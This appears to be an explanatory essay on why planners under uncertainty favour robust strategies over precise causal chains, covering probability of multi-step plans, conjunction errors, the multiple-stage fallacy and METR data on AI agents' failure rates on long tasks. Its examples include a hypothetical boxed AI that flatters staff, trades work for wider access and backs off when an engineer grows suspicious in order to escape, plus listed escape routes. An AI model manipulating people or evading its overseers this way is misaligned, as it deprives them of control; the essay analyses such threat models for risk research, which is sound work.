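# Why capable planners under uncertainty prefer robust strategies to precise causal chains

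## Two kinds of plan and the question they raise

Planning under uncertainty means choosing what to do without knowing exactly what will result. Roboticists, economists, engineers and soldiers all have theories of it, and their work contrasts two kinds of plan. A planner (a person, an organisation or a machine) can work out a particular sequence of events that leads to the goal and count on every event in it, or choose a way of acting that turns out acceptably well under many different courses of events. The contrast also matters to researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), because they have to assume something about how an AI system plans when they describe how it might pursue harmful aims.

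An extreme example of a plan that depends on a particular sequence of events comes from conversations about AI risk. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson describe and reject it in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The makers of a very capable AI have put it "in a box", where it can only talk to someone. It says something that leads its listener to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person she sees. That starts a sequence of events too intricate for any human to understand, which ends with nanofactories (hypothetical machines that build things at the scale of molecules) that can kill everyone.

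Heninger and Johnson call this story ridiculous, arguing that chaos makes some link in the sequence unpredictable for any intelligence. They also admit that they never found the story in writing and know it only from "oral tradition", and that few people's views on AI safety depend on it. It is therefore a poor guide to what worried researchers believe, but it is useful as a limiting case, a plan that depends entirely on foresight.

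Now imagine another AI in the same box with the same aim, but without the ability to predict conversations between strangers. It talks to many people over several months. It does useful work for one of them and asks for wider access in return, flatters another, and keeps track of who responds. When an engineer grows suspicious, it drops the subject and turns to somebody else. It prefers steps that leave it more ways forward, even if it doesn't yet know which it will use. Nobody, including the AI, could write down in advance the sequence of events by which it gets out, and it may never get out. But it has been able to keep trying after each failure so far, whereas the plan of the AI that relied on a tone of voice depended on one remark and on everything after it going right.

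### What a plan depends on

In computer science, a plan specifies how a decision maker will behave. In *A plan*, a page of a textbook on planning algorithms, LaValle (2020) describes the simplest kind as a sequence of actions, but also allows plans in which the action depends on the situation the decision maker has reached. This definition is broader than the everyday one. Under it, a traveller who decides to take the first train north has a plan, even if she doesn't yet know which train that will be.

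Suppose a woman has a job interview at three o'clock in a city she can reach only by changing trains. Her itinerary leaves six minutes for the change. She will be on time if the bus to the station and the first train are punctual, and the second train runs and leaves from its usual platform. Her itinerary is a precise causal chain, a plan that works only if a particular sequence of events occurs as foreseen.

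She could instead set out two hours earlier, change at a junction where trains to the city leave every quarter of an hour, and carry enough money for a taxi. That would be a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many different courses of events but isn't the best in all of them. On a day when all the trains run on time, the tight itinerary is better, because the cautious traveller spends the early afternoon waiting in a café near the office. Whether the robustness is worth two hours depends on how much she wants the job.

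Plans also differ in whether they use information that arrives during execution. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance and carried out regardless of what happens on the way. LaValle writes in *1.5 Organization of the Book* (2020) that the planner ignores any errors that occur during execution and goes ahead as planned. A traveller follows an open-loop plan if she walks to platform 4 because her itinerary lists it, even though the departure board shows platform 9. If she reads the board and goes to platform 9, her plan is closed-loop, meaning that each action depends on what she has observed so far. Her observations need not be complete. If the board is dark and her phone has no signal, she can still go by her watch and the last announcement she heard.

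Open-loop plans work well when actions have predictable effects, as when someone dials the combination of a safe. When chance affects the outcome, LaValle argues in *10.1.3 A Plan and Its Execution* (2020), we have to distinguish a plan from its execution, because the same plan from the same starting point can lead to different results. Our traveller could follow her six-minute itinerary and arrive on Monday but miss the interview on Tuesday, so her arrival on Monday is weak evidence that the itinerary was a good one.

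Robust strategies are often closed-loop, but the two properties are distinct. A traveller who leaves three hours early and never looks at a board has a fairly robust strategy without any feedback. Feedback also doesn't guarantee robustness, because observation helps only someone who has another action available. If the railway cancels the last train of the day, a traveller waiting for it is stuck however closely she watches the board. The AI in the tone-of-voice story has neither feedback nor another action available. It speaks once, and the events that matter then take place among people it cannot see or reach.

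Feedback also lets a planner rely less on prediction. LaValle's *8.1 Motivation* (2020), from his textbook chapter on feedback, describes two ways of coping with an unpredictable future. One is to model explicitly how events might depart from the plan, which he calls extremely challenging. The other is to plan as if there were no uncertainty, but to assign an action to every situation in case the planner ends up somewhere unexpected. "Take the next train that stops in the city" is a rule of the second kind. The traveller can apply it at any station and at any hour without statistics on delays.

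### Threat models and manipulation

A threat model is an account of the steps by which a particular harm could happen. A family has made one if they have worked out how a burglar would climb the back fence and get in through the kitchen window while everyone is at work. The *threat models* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, calls such an account a "story". The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) sets a higher standard in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, where a threat model is a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe.

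Bales thinks a threat model can be useful even if it doesn't describe the most probable future. He compares threat modelling to NASA's study of how a space mission could go badly wrong, where a failure deserves attention if it is plausible enough, even though nobody thinks it inevitable. Pointing out that events are unlikely to unfold exactly as described is therefore a weak objection to a threat model. The same mechanism might produce the harm by a slightly different route, so a critic has to challenge the mechanism itself.

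Threat models nonetheless tend to read like precise causal chains, and with good reason, because an analyst cannot test or block a step that nobody has named. In its framework for handling severe AI risks, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal pathways that could produce them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses such documents from AI developers, recommends that Meta identify the individual steps of each pathway more precisely, with tools such as event trees (diagrams that branch wherever events could go more than one way). But when someone writes out only one branch, the result looks like a plan that needs every one of its steps.

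That inference is a mistake, as the traveller's case shows. Once she has reached her interview, she can recount the journey as a chain: this bus, that train, platform 9, a taxi for the last mile. Her account is true, but it leaves out several other routes that would also have got her there. A threat model is likewise an analyst's description, and its structure can differ from that of the planner's own plan. Some threat models have no planner. In the one that Bales explores, disinformation, easier access to dangerous weapons, growing inequality and other harms make each other worse until they amount to a catastrophe that no one need have intended.

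In many threat models, the planner has to work through people to get what it wants, so it might manipulate them. Manipulation, in the broad sense used here, is influencing people by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their judgement. Suppose the traveller's brother does not want her to take the job. If he shows her that the firm is close to bankruptcy, he is using rational persuasion. If he locks the front door, he is coercing her. If he sets the kitchen clock back to make her late, makes her feel guilty about leaving their parents, or sulks until she gives in, he is manipulating her.

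Philosophers disagree about what these last three tactics have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines it as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. This definition clearly covers the clock but fits the sulking less well, since the sister can see what her brother is doing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation by its method, which is to deliberately circumvent or weaken a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception as a special case and counts failed attempts as manipulation.

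The broad sense of manipulation usefully includes open pressure, since an AI that openly played on someone's loneliness would be as much of a worry as one that lied. It also covers very different plans. The remark that alters a listener's tone of voice would be manipulation because it works on her without her knowledge. But in the standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving wants Tonya to change her mind and has ten tactics to choose from, including charm, exaggeration, guilt and constant nagging. He can try guilt if he sees that charm has failed, so he doesn't need to predict what Tonya will say to her neighbour next week.

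### Three separate claims

Anyone arguing against the tone-of-voice story can easily conflate three claims: that long chains rarely succeed, that nobody can predict the future in detail, and that a capable planner would therefore act differently. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

The evidence on whether long chains succeed comes from probability calculations and from counts of how often people and machines complete tasks with many steps. Success depends on how reliable each step is, whether one failure makes the next more likely, and whether the planner can retry a step. Length alone is weak evidence that a chain will fail, since a computer program can run millions of steps without a fault when each step is almost certain to work.

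Researchers can measure the limits of prediction. Physicists can determine how fast a small error grows in a given system, and others can compare old forecasts of elections, wars or prices with what happened. The limits may differ a good deal between systems, and between detailed and rough forecasts. For example, an insurer can't predict which houses will burn down this year but can predict fairly well how many will.

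It is easy to find examples where one of these two claims holds without the other. A gambler who needs twenty coin tosses in a row to come up heads will almost certainly lose, though the odds are known exactly and no better theory of coins would help. A gambler who stakes everything on a single spin of the roulette wheel has a one-step plan with a highly unpredictable outcome. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

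The claim that a capable planner would act differently combines a judgement about which plans serve a planner best with a prediction that a capable planner would recognise those plans and choose them. Decision theory and the practice of professional planners, such as military staffs, are relevant to the judgement. Assessing the prediction requires looking at how planners behave, including AI agents, which Bengio and colleagues describe as systems that use tools and interact with their environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

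The word "therefore" in that claim also needs defending, because a planner could end up with a precise causal chain even if long chains usually fail and detailed forecasts are usually wrong. Someone with only one way out of a burning building will take it, however many things have to go right. For another planner, a robust strategy may take more resources than the goal is worth, and a third may overrate its own foresight.

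A planner that cannot predict the future still has to choose, and some choices may be better than others. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) make this the starting point of their method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the research organisation RAND. They ask how people can choose actions today that will be consistent with their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. A government could make progress on the first question without answering the second.

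Refuting the tone-of-voice story therefore refutes only one plan. It doesn't rule out an AI that talks to many people and keeps its options open, because that AI never relied on foreseeing the whole sequence. The claim that capable planners avoid precise causal chains doesn't establish how dangerous such an AI would be. It mainly concerns how many approaches a planner tries, how closely it watches the results, and what it keeps in reserve. These features could make the AI more or less dangerous. People can stop a precise causal chain by breaking one link, but that isn't enough to stop a planner with other routes. However, such a planner also has to act more often and learn from failed attempts, and people might notice each failure.

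## How the odds of success fall as steps are added

A precise causal chain succeeds only if every event in it happens. To work out its odds we need the conditional probability of each event, which is the probability of that event given that certain others have happened. For a chain of three events A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and a longer chain adds one more factor for each extra event. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B) again. It holds for any events, whether or not they influence each other.

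Suppose the traveller with six minutes to change trains has recorded that her bus is punctual on 90% of days. On those days the first train is punctual 95% of the time, and when both are punctual the second train leaves from its usual platform 95% of the time. Her chance of a smooth journey is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. She would get the wrong answer if she used the first train's punctuality over the whole year, because snow delays buses and trains together, so the train is more likely to be punctual on days when the bus is.

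Steps are independent if success at one doesn't change the odds at any other. A chain of n independent steps, each with probability p of success, succeeds with probability pⁿ. Ten steps at 0.9 each give a success probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

| Chance of success at each step | All of 10 steps | All of 30 steps | Steps needed to bring the odds below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 69 |
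| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 4 |

When failures are rare, a chain's odds of success depend almost entirely on the number of steps multiplied by the chance of failure at each. A hundred steps that each fail 1% of the time have about the same odds as ten steps that each fail 10% of the time. To double a chain's length without lowering its odds, a planner therefore has to make each step about half as likely to fail.

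Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the estimated odds too high or too low. Ten steps that each work on 90% of days could all work on anywhere from 0% to 90% of days. The figure is 90% if they all fail on the same days, and 0% if exactly one fails each day, in rotation. Shared causes of failure, such as the snow, raise the odds towards the top of this range. Steps that use up something later steps need lower them. A liar who needs ten people to believe him has worse odds with the tenth if the first nine have begun to compare notes. The assumption matters much less when the steps are very reliable, since ten steps that each work 99% of the time will all work between 90% and 99% of the time, however they depend on each other.

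### Seventy clearances in Oakland

The political scientists Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) used this arithmetic in *Implementation*, first published in 1973, to explain why a federal jobs programme had achieved so little. The US Economic Development Administration (EDA) wanted to create permanent jobs for minority residents of Oakland, California. According to O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the plan was for the agency to pay for a hangar and a terminal, and for a private company to lease the terminal, expand its business and hire minority workers. The agency had the money, local people seemed to favour the project and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground.

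Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points in the programme's history. Many of these required several parties to agree, which brought the number of separate clearances to 70. If each clearance has a 99% chance and all are independent, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%, so the programme is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. At 90% per clearance, the chance falls to about one in 1,600, and at 80% to about one in six million.

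Pressman and Wildavsky found that the causes of failure, in a phrase that O'Toole quotes, "were of a prosaic and everyday character": people had to give their approval and then keep to what they had agreed. Participants could support the aim and still slow the work down, because they had other things to do. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, mentions that the agency set up a special task force to speed up the Oakland projects, but its Washington staff apparently didn't share the task force's sense of urgency. The more clearances a programme needs, the more of these delays it faces, and the more time there is for earlier agreements to break down. Pressman and Wildavsky therefore advised programme designers to keep the chain of steps short.

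Oakland gives the arithmetic only limited support. As O'Toole points out, Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the case afterwards, so the 70 clearances explain a failure they already knew about. It's also unclear how complete the failure was. By the end of 1972 the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in the city, with long delays and cost overruns. Pressman and Wildavsky judged the effort a failure except for a small health centre. The mayor, John Reading, replied that a new port terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minority workers. Miernyk thought the dispute hard to settle because the regular employment figures covered five counties and couldn't isolate Oakland. If the mayor was right, much of the chain was completed, though late and over budget.

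Some links in Oakland were also weak in themselves. Many of the young people the programme was meant to help had left school without basic skills, so the projects depended on training, and an earlier scheme to prepare them for work had not done well. Even a five-step programme could have failed for this reason. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the figures of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80, and noted that another critic, Elinor Bowen, had already relaxed the assumption of independence. The calculation is still correct if the clearances are independent and a single refusal ends the programme, but in Oakland refusals and hesitations seem mostly to have caused delays.

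### How people judge compound events

Few planners multiply the odds of each step before they start. Most judge a plan as a whole, and experiments suggest that they tend to rate it too highly. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment of this design. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times running from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most chose the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, compared with 0.5 for the single draw.

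The participants made the opposite mistake with a disjunctive event, which happens if at least one of several things happens. They preferred the same even bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, although the second bet would have won 52% of the time. In each case, the wrong choice lowered the chance of winning by only two percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

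Tversky and Kahneman explain both mistakes by anchoring, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. People start from the 90% chance of drawing a single red marble and don't move far enough down. Tversky and Kahneman found the same habit when they gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median guess was 2,250, and it was only 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Developing a new product requires each of a series of events to occur, so they expect people to be too optimistic about finishing it at all, or on time. They also expect people to underestimate the risk of a nuclear reactor breaking down, since the failure of any one essential part can cause it.

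A conjunction (two things both being true) can't be more probable than either of them alone, because every case of both is also a case of each. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge it to be more probable anyway. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second. When people rated the two statements on a scale instead, 82% of undergraduates made the mistake, as did 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Practising physicians also made it in their own field. When they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, they placed the combination of an unlikely symptom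 and a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases.

The experiment most relevant to plans used professional forecasters. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The combination apparently seemed more likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

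A second experiment supports this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer was chosen by 58%. When the question instead paired one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake. A causal or statistical link between the parts makes the whole seem likely, and the steps of a plan have such links, as do those of the tone-of-voice story in the previous section. "An AI talks its way out of its box" must be more probable than any detailed version of how it does so, but the detailed version may feel more convincing.

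These experiments don't measure how often people misjudge real plans, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to elicit the error. The error was also less common when students estimated numbers of people instead of percentages. In the heart-attack survey, 65% of those estimating percentages gave the conjunction a higher figure than heart attacks alone. The share was 25% among those who estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% among those who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use different strategies to assess conjunctions, so anchoring may be only part of the explanation. Still, a planner who writes the steps down and counts cases will probably do better than one who asks whether the story is coherent.

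### The multiple-stage fallacy

Writing the steps down can also lead to estimates that are far too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes how someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He thinks people can make almost any outcome look unlikely this way, including outcomes that then occur.

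His main example is a forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination in 2016. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put them at 2%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass:

1. the free-for-all of the early campaign
2. heightened scrutiny
3. the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire
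4. the winnowing of the field
5. the accumulation of delegates
6. the endgame, a possible fight at the party convention

Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each of the six stages, which makes the chance of passing all six at best 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied at best a 25% chance of passing the other two, but people betting in prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

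Yudkowsky's most important criticism is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The multiplication rule requires the probability of each stage given that all the earlier ones went well. If Trump has won the early states and outlasted most of his rivals, he is probably a stronger candidate than he looked in August, so his odds of collecting enough delegates should rise. Silver knew the rule, but Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know it don't revise their views enough when they imagine a surprise, compared with how much they do when it happens.

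An example with invented numbers shows how large this error can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a candidate is much stronger than he looks and would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he is as weak as he looks and would pass each with probability 0.4. In August, his chance of passing any one stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. His chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%, seven times the result of multiplying six 50% chances together. If he has passed the first four by March, the forecaster should be more than 86% sure that he is strong and should give him a 72% chance of passing the last two. The forecaster can therefore consistently say 50% for each stage in August and 72% for the last two stages together in March.

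The second error is to overlook other routes to the outcome. If the outcome doesn't require every stage on the list, the product of the stages' probabilities is the probability of only one route. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error mattered much to Silver's forecast, but it did apply to the last stage, because Trump collected so many delegates that there was no convention fight.

The third error comes from people's reluctance to give probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose the true chance of an outcome is 0.9 and somebody divides it into ten stages. The conditional probabilities must then average about 0.99. A cautious person who says 0.9 for each stage may not seem pessimistic, but ends up with only 0.35 for the outcome. A sceptic who wants a lower figure can add more stages. Yudkowsky points out that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk of this error, because they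 have learned to distrust numbers like 0.99.

Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later wrote "we basically got the Republican race wrong". In Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, a rival forecaster thought that the six stages had committed Silver's website to a wrong path. Neither remark shows that 2% was unreasonable in August, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky allows that a low figure might not have been crazy. The gap between 25% and 74% in March is better evidence, because by then the forecast's logic clearly no longer matched the available information.

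Several readers disagreed with Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in this way. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so if the inputs are the right conditional probabilities, the product is exactly the probability that all the stages occur. One commenter complained that the name blurs the difference between analysing an event in stages and making particular mistakes while doing so. Another recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time and didn't think it inaccurate. This is only one person's recollection, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the method is bound to fail.

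Yudkowsky had also named the blogger Jeff Kaufman as a worse offender than Silver. Kaufman had broken down the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Some readers couldn't find the alleged errors in his list, but one of them explained why such errors are hard to avoid. On Kaufman's figures, there was roughly a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would make it more likely that somebody also develops the technology for revival. To calculate the odds properly, Kaufman would have had to think through some 30 probabilities this way, each assuming that every earlier step had succeeded. He later made a shorter model without the steps he considered very likely to succeed.

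Arguments that list many routes to an outcome can also be abused, in this case to make the outcome look too likely. Someone who lists ten ways for an AI to escape its developers' control, gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent will arrive at 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the right figure for each was 2%, the answer is 18%. The error again comes from reluctance to use extreme numbers, which makes small chances too large, and a longer list makes it worse. The routes may also share an obstacle. If all ten require the AI to copy itself out of a data centre and it can't, none of them will work, however many are listed.

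People can therefore overestimate a chain's odds when they judge it as a story and underestimate them when they multiply cautious guesses. A forecaster can check for both errors by estimating the outcome directly as well as in stages, then looking for the stage that accounts for any large difference. Silver could have asked whether someone who had survived the first four stages really had only an even chance at the fifth.

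### Observers and planners

To estimate how likely an event is, an observer has to count every way it could happen. Correctly multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one chain gives only a lower bound, because other chains may lead to the same event.

A planner who relies on one chain has only that chain's odds of success, because other routes don't help a traveller who has no time or money to take them. The objection about overlooked alternatives therefore doesn't apply to her unless she can switch. The other two errors still matter. If she underestimates the chance of making each connection, or forgets that a good start suggests the later connections are more likely to work too, she may give up a journey that would have succeeded.

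The number of steps also matters differently to an observer and a planner. An observer could split "Trump wins enough delegates" into fifty state contests without changing Trump's chances, because the right conditional probabilities would multiply to the same figure. A planner can change what the plan depends on. If the traveller finds a direct train, she no longer has to make the connection, and her odds improve unless the direct train is much less reliable than the two connecting trains together.

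A plan with more steps can still be the better one. Ten steps that each have a 99% chance of success will all succeed about 90% of the time, which is better than a single step with an 80% chance. An extra step can also make later steps more likely to succeed, as when a climber spends a day studying the route. A sensible planner compares whole plans by their odds, the resources they require and the value of success, and might accept a 35% chance if success were valuable enough.

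The same arithmetic applies to the tone-of-voice story. Suppose it has 50 links, and each has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones held. The plan then works about once in 200 attempts. At 99.9% per link, it works 95% of the time. This calculation doesn't show whether an AI could predict people that well. For more ordinary work, researchers can estimate the per-step reliability of today's AI agents from how often they finish tasks of different lengths.

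## What long tasks done by AI agents show about accumulating failure

Researchers rarely know how many steps an AI agent's task contains, so they can't calculate its chance of success by multiplying the success rates of the steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

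METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An agent attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

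An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a freelancer could do in two hours on the first day. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### Ord's half-life

In March 2025 the best agent used the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It seems odd that an agent could manage a one-hour task but not a two-hour task, if the second is just two one-hour tasks in a row. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, is then constant, and its chance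 of success is

P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The same formula describes radioactive decay, so Ord calls T the agent's half-life. The chance of success is 50% at T, 25% at twice T and about 6% at four times T. Doubling the length squares the chance, because the agent has to get through the first half and then through another half that is just as hard.

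A chain of many short, equal and independent steps would behave this way if failure at any step ended it. Ord therefore took the fit with METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many sequential subtasks, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord's model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long. METR estimated the 80% length for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 minutes, a quarter of its half-life, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. On his model, the same agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

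Humans fitted the model less well. Those who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would have left them with a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.)

### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Engineers and medical statisticians often use it to describe how the risk of failure changes with time. In terms of the half-success length T, its formula is

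P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The extra number k sets the shape of the curve. If k is 1, the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls.

Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because every model's value was significantly below 1. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. k clusters around 0.6 for AI agents and is about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into a task.

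| Task length | Success if k = 1 (constant hazard rate) | Success if k = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | Success if k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| One quarter of T | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice T | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times T | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times T | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

At four times the half-success length, an agent with k at 0.6 succeeds about 20% of the time, whereas Ord's first model, which assumed a constant failure rate, predicted 6%. The correction raises predicted success on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. For an agent with a half-success length of ten hours, the constant-rate model predicts 99% reliability on tasks of up to about nine minutes. With k at 0.6, that limit falls to about half a minute.

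The data don't settle how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts that length about 20 times higher, so Ord calls such figures deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. These figures matter most for judging whether an agent could carry out a precise causal chain, since even with 99% reliability at each step, Oakland's 70 clearances would have had only about an even chance of all being granted.

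Newer models have improved almost entirely by failing less often at every point in a task. Their k has hardly changed, so their curve still differs in shape from the human one.

### Why the hazard rate might fall

METR records whether an agent completes a task, not when it fails, and the curves come from comparing short tasks with long ones. A falling hazard rate could therefore mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, or it could reflect differences between the short and long tasks.

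Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of task and has a constant hazard rate on each, with a half-life of ten hours on the easy kind and 20 minutes on the hard kind. Averaged over both, it succeeds at 53% of one-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. If it had the same constant hazard rate on all tasks, its success rate would fall from 53% to 8%. The average falls more slowly because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour, so lengthening them to four hours adds few failures. Ord anticipated this in a footnote and pointed out that mixing people of different ability would have the same effect on the human curve.

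METR's results for an agent using GPT-5 are good evidence that difficulty varies this much. The agent had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on each of six attempts, only about one task in 32 would have had the same result every time.

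Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though each is a tenfold increase. A single curve fitted to all these lengths may misstate the hazard rate at some of them.

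The other explanation is recovery from errors. An agent that notices a failed test and repairs its code can still complete a task that the mistake would otherwise have made it fail. Humans' success rates fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer, which is what we would expect if humans recover from errors better. Ord suggested this as one possible reason, but METR's totals aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the mixing of abilities.

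The two explanations have different consequences for a planner. If task difficulty varies, a good start is mainly a sign that the task suits the agent, just as Trump's early wins in the previous section were a sign that he was a strong candidate. It doesn't make the remaining steps safer. If agents recover from errors, the planner can improve its odds, for example by testing its work more often.

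### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Experiments that track every step can show how errors build up within a single task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts with independent steps, like those in the previous section. If a model's accuracy at each step is p, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely change the score on a test of short questions, can make the feasible task ten times longer.

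Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did this almost perfectly on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones also knew how to do the task.

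Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the hazard rate was rising. Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and models copying the pattern of their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When the record was entirely correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and making models bigger didn't remove it.

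Self-conditioning would make a precise causal chain worse than the multiplication rule suggests, because each error makes later steps more likely to fail. But versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason this way. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

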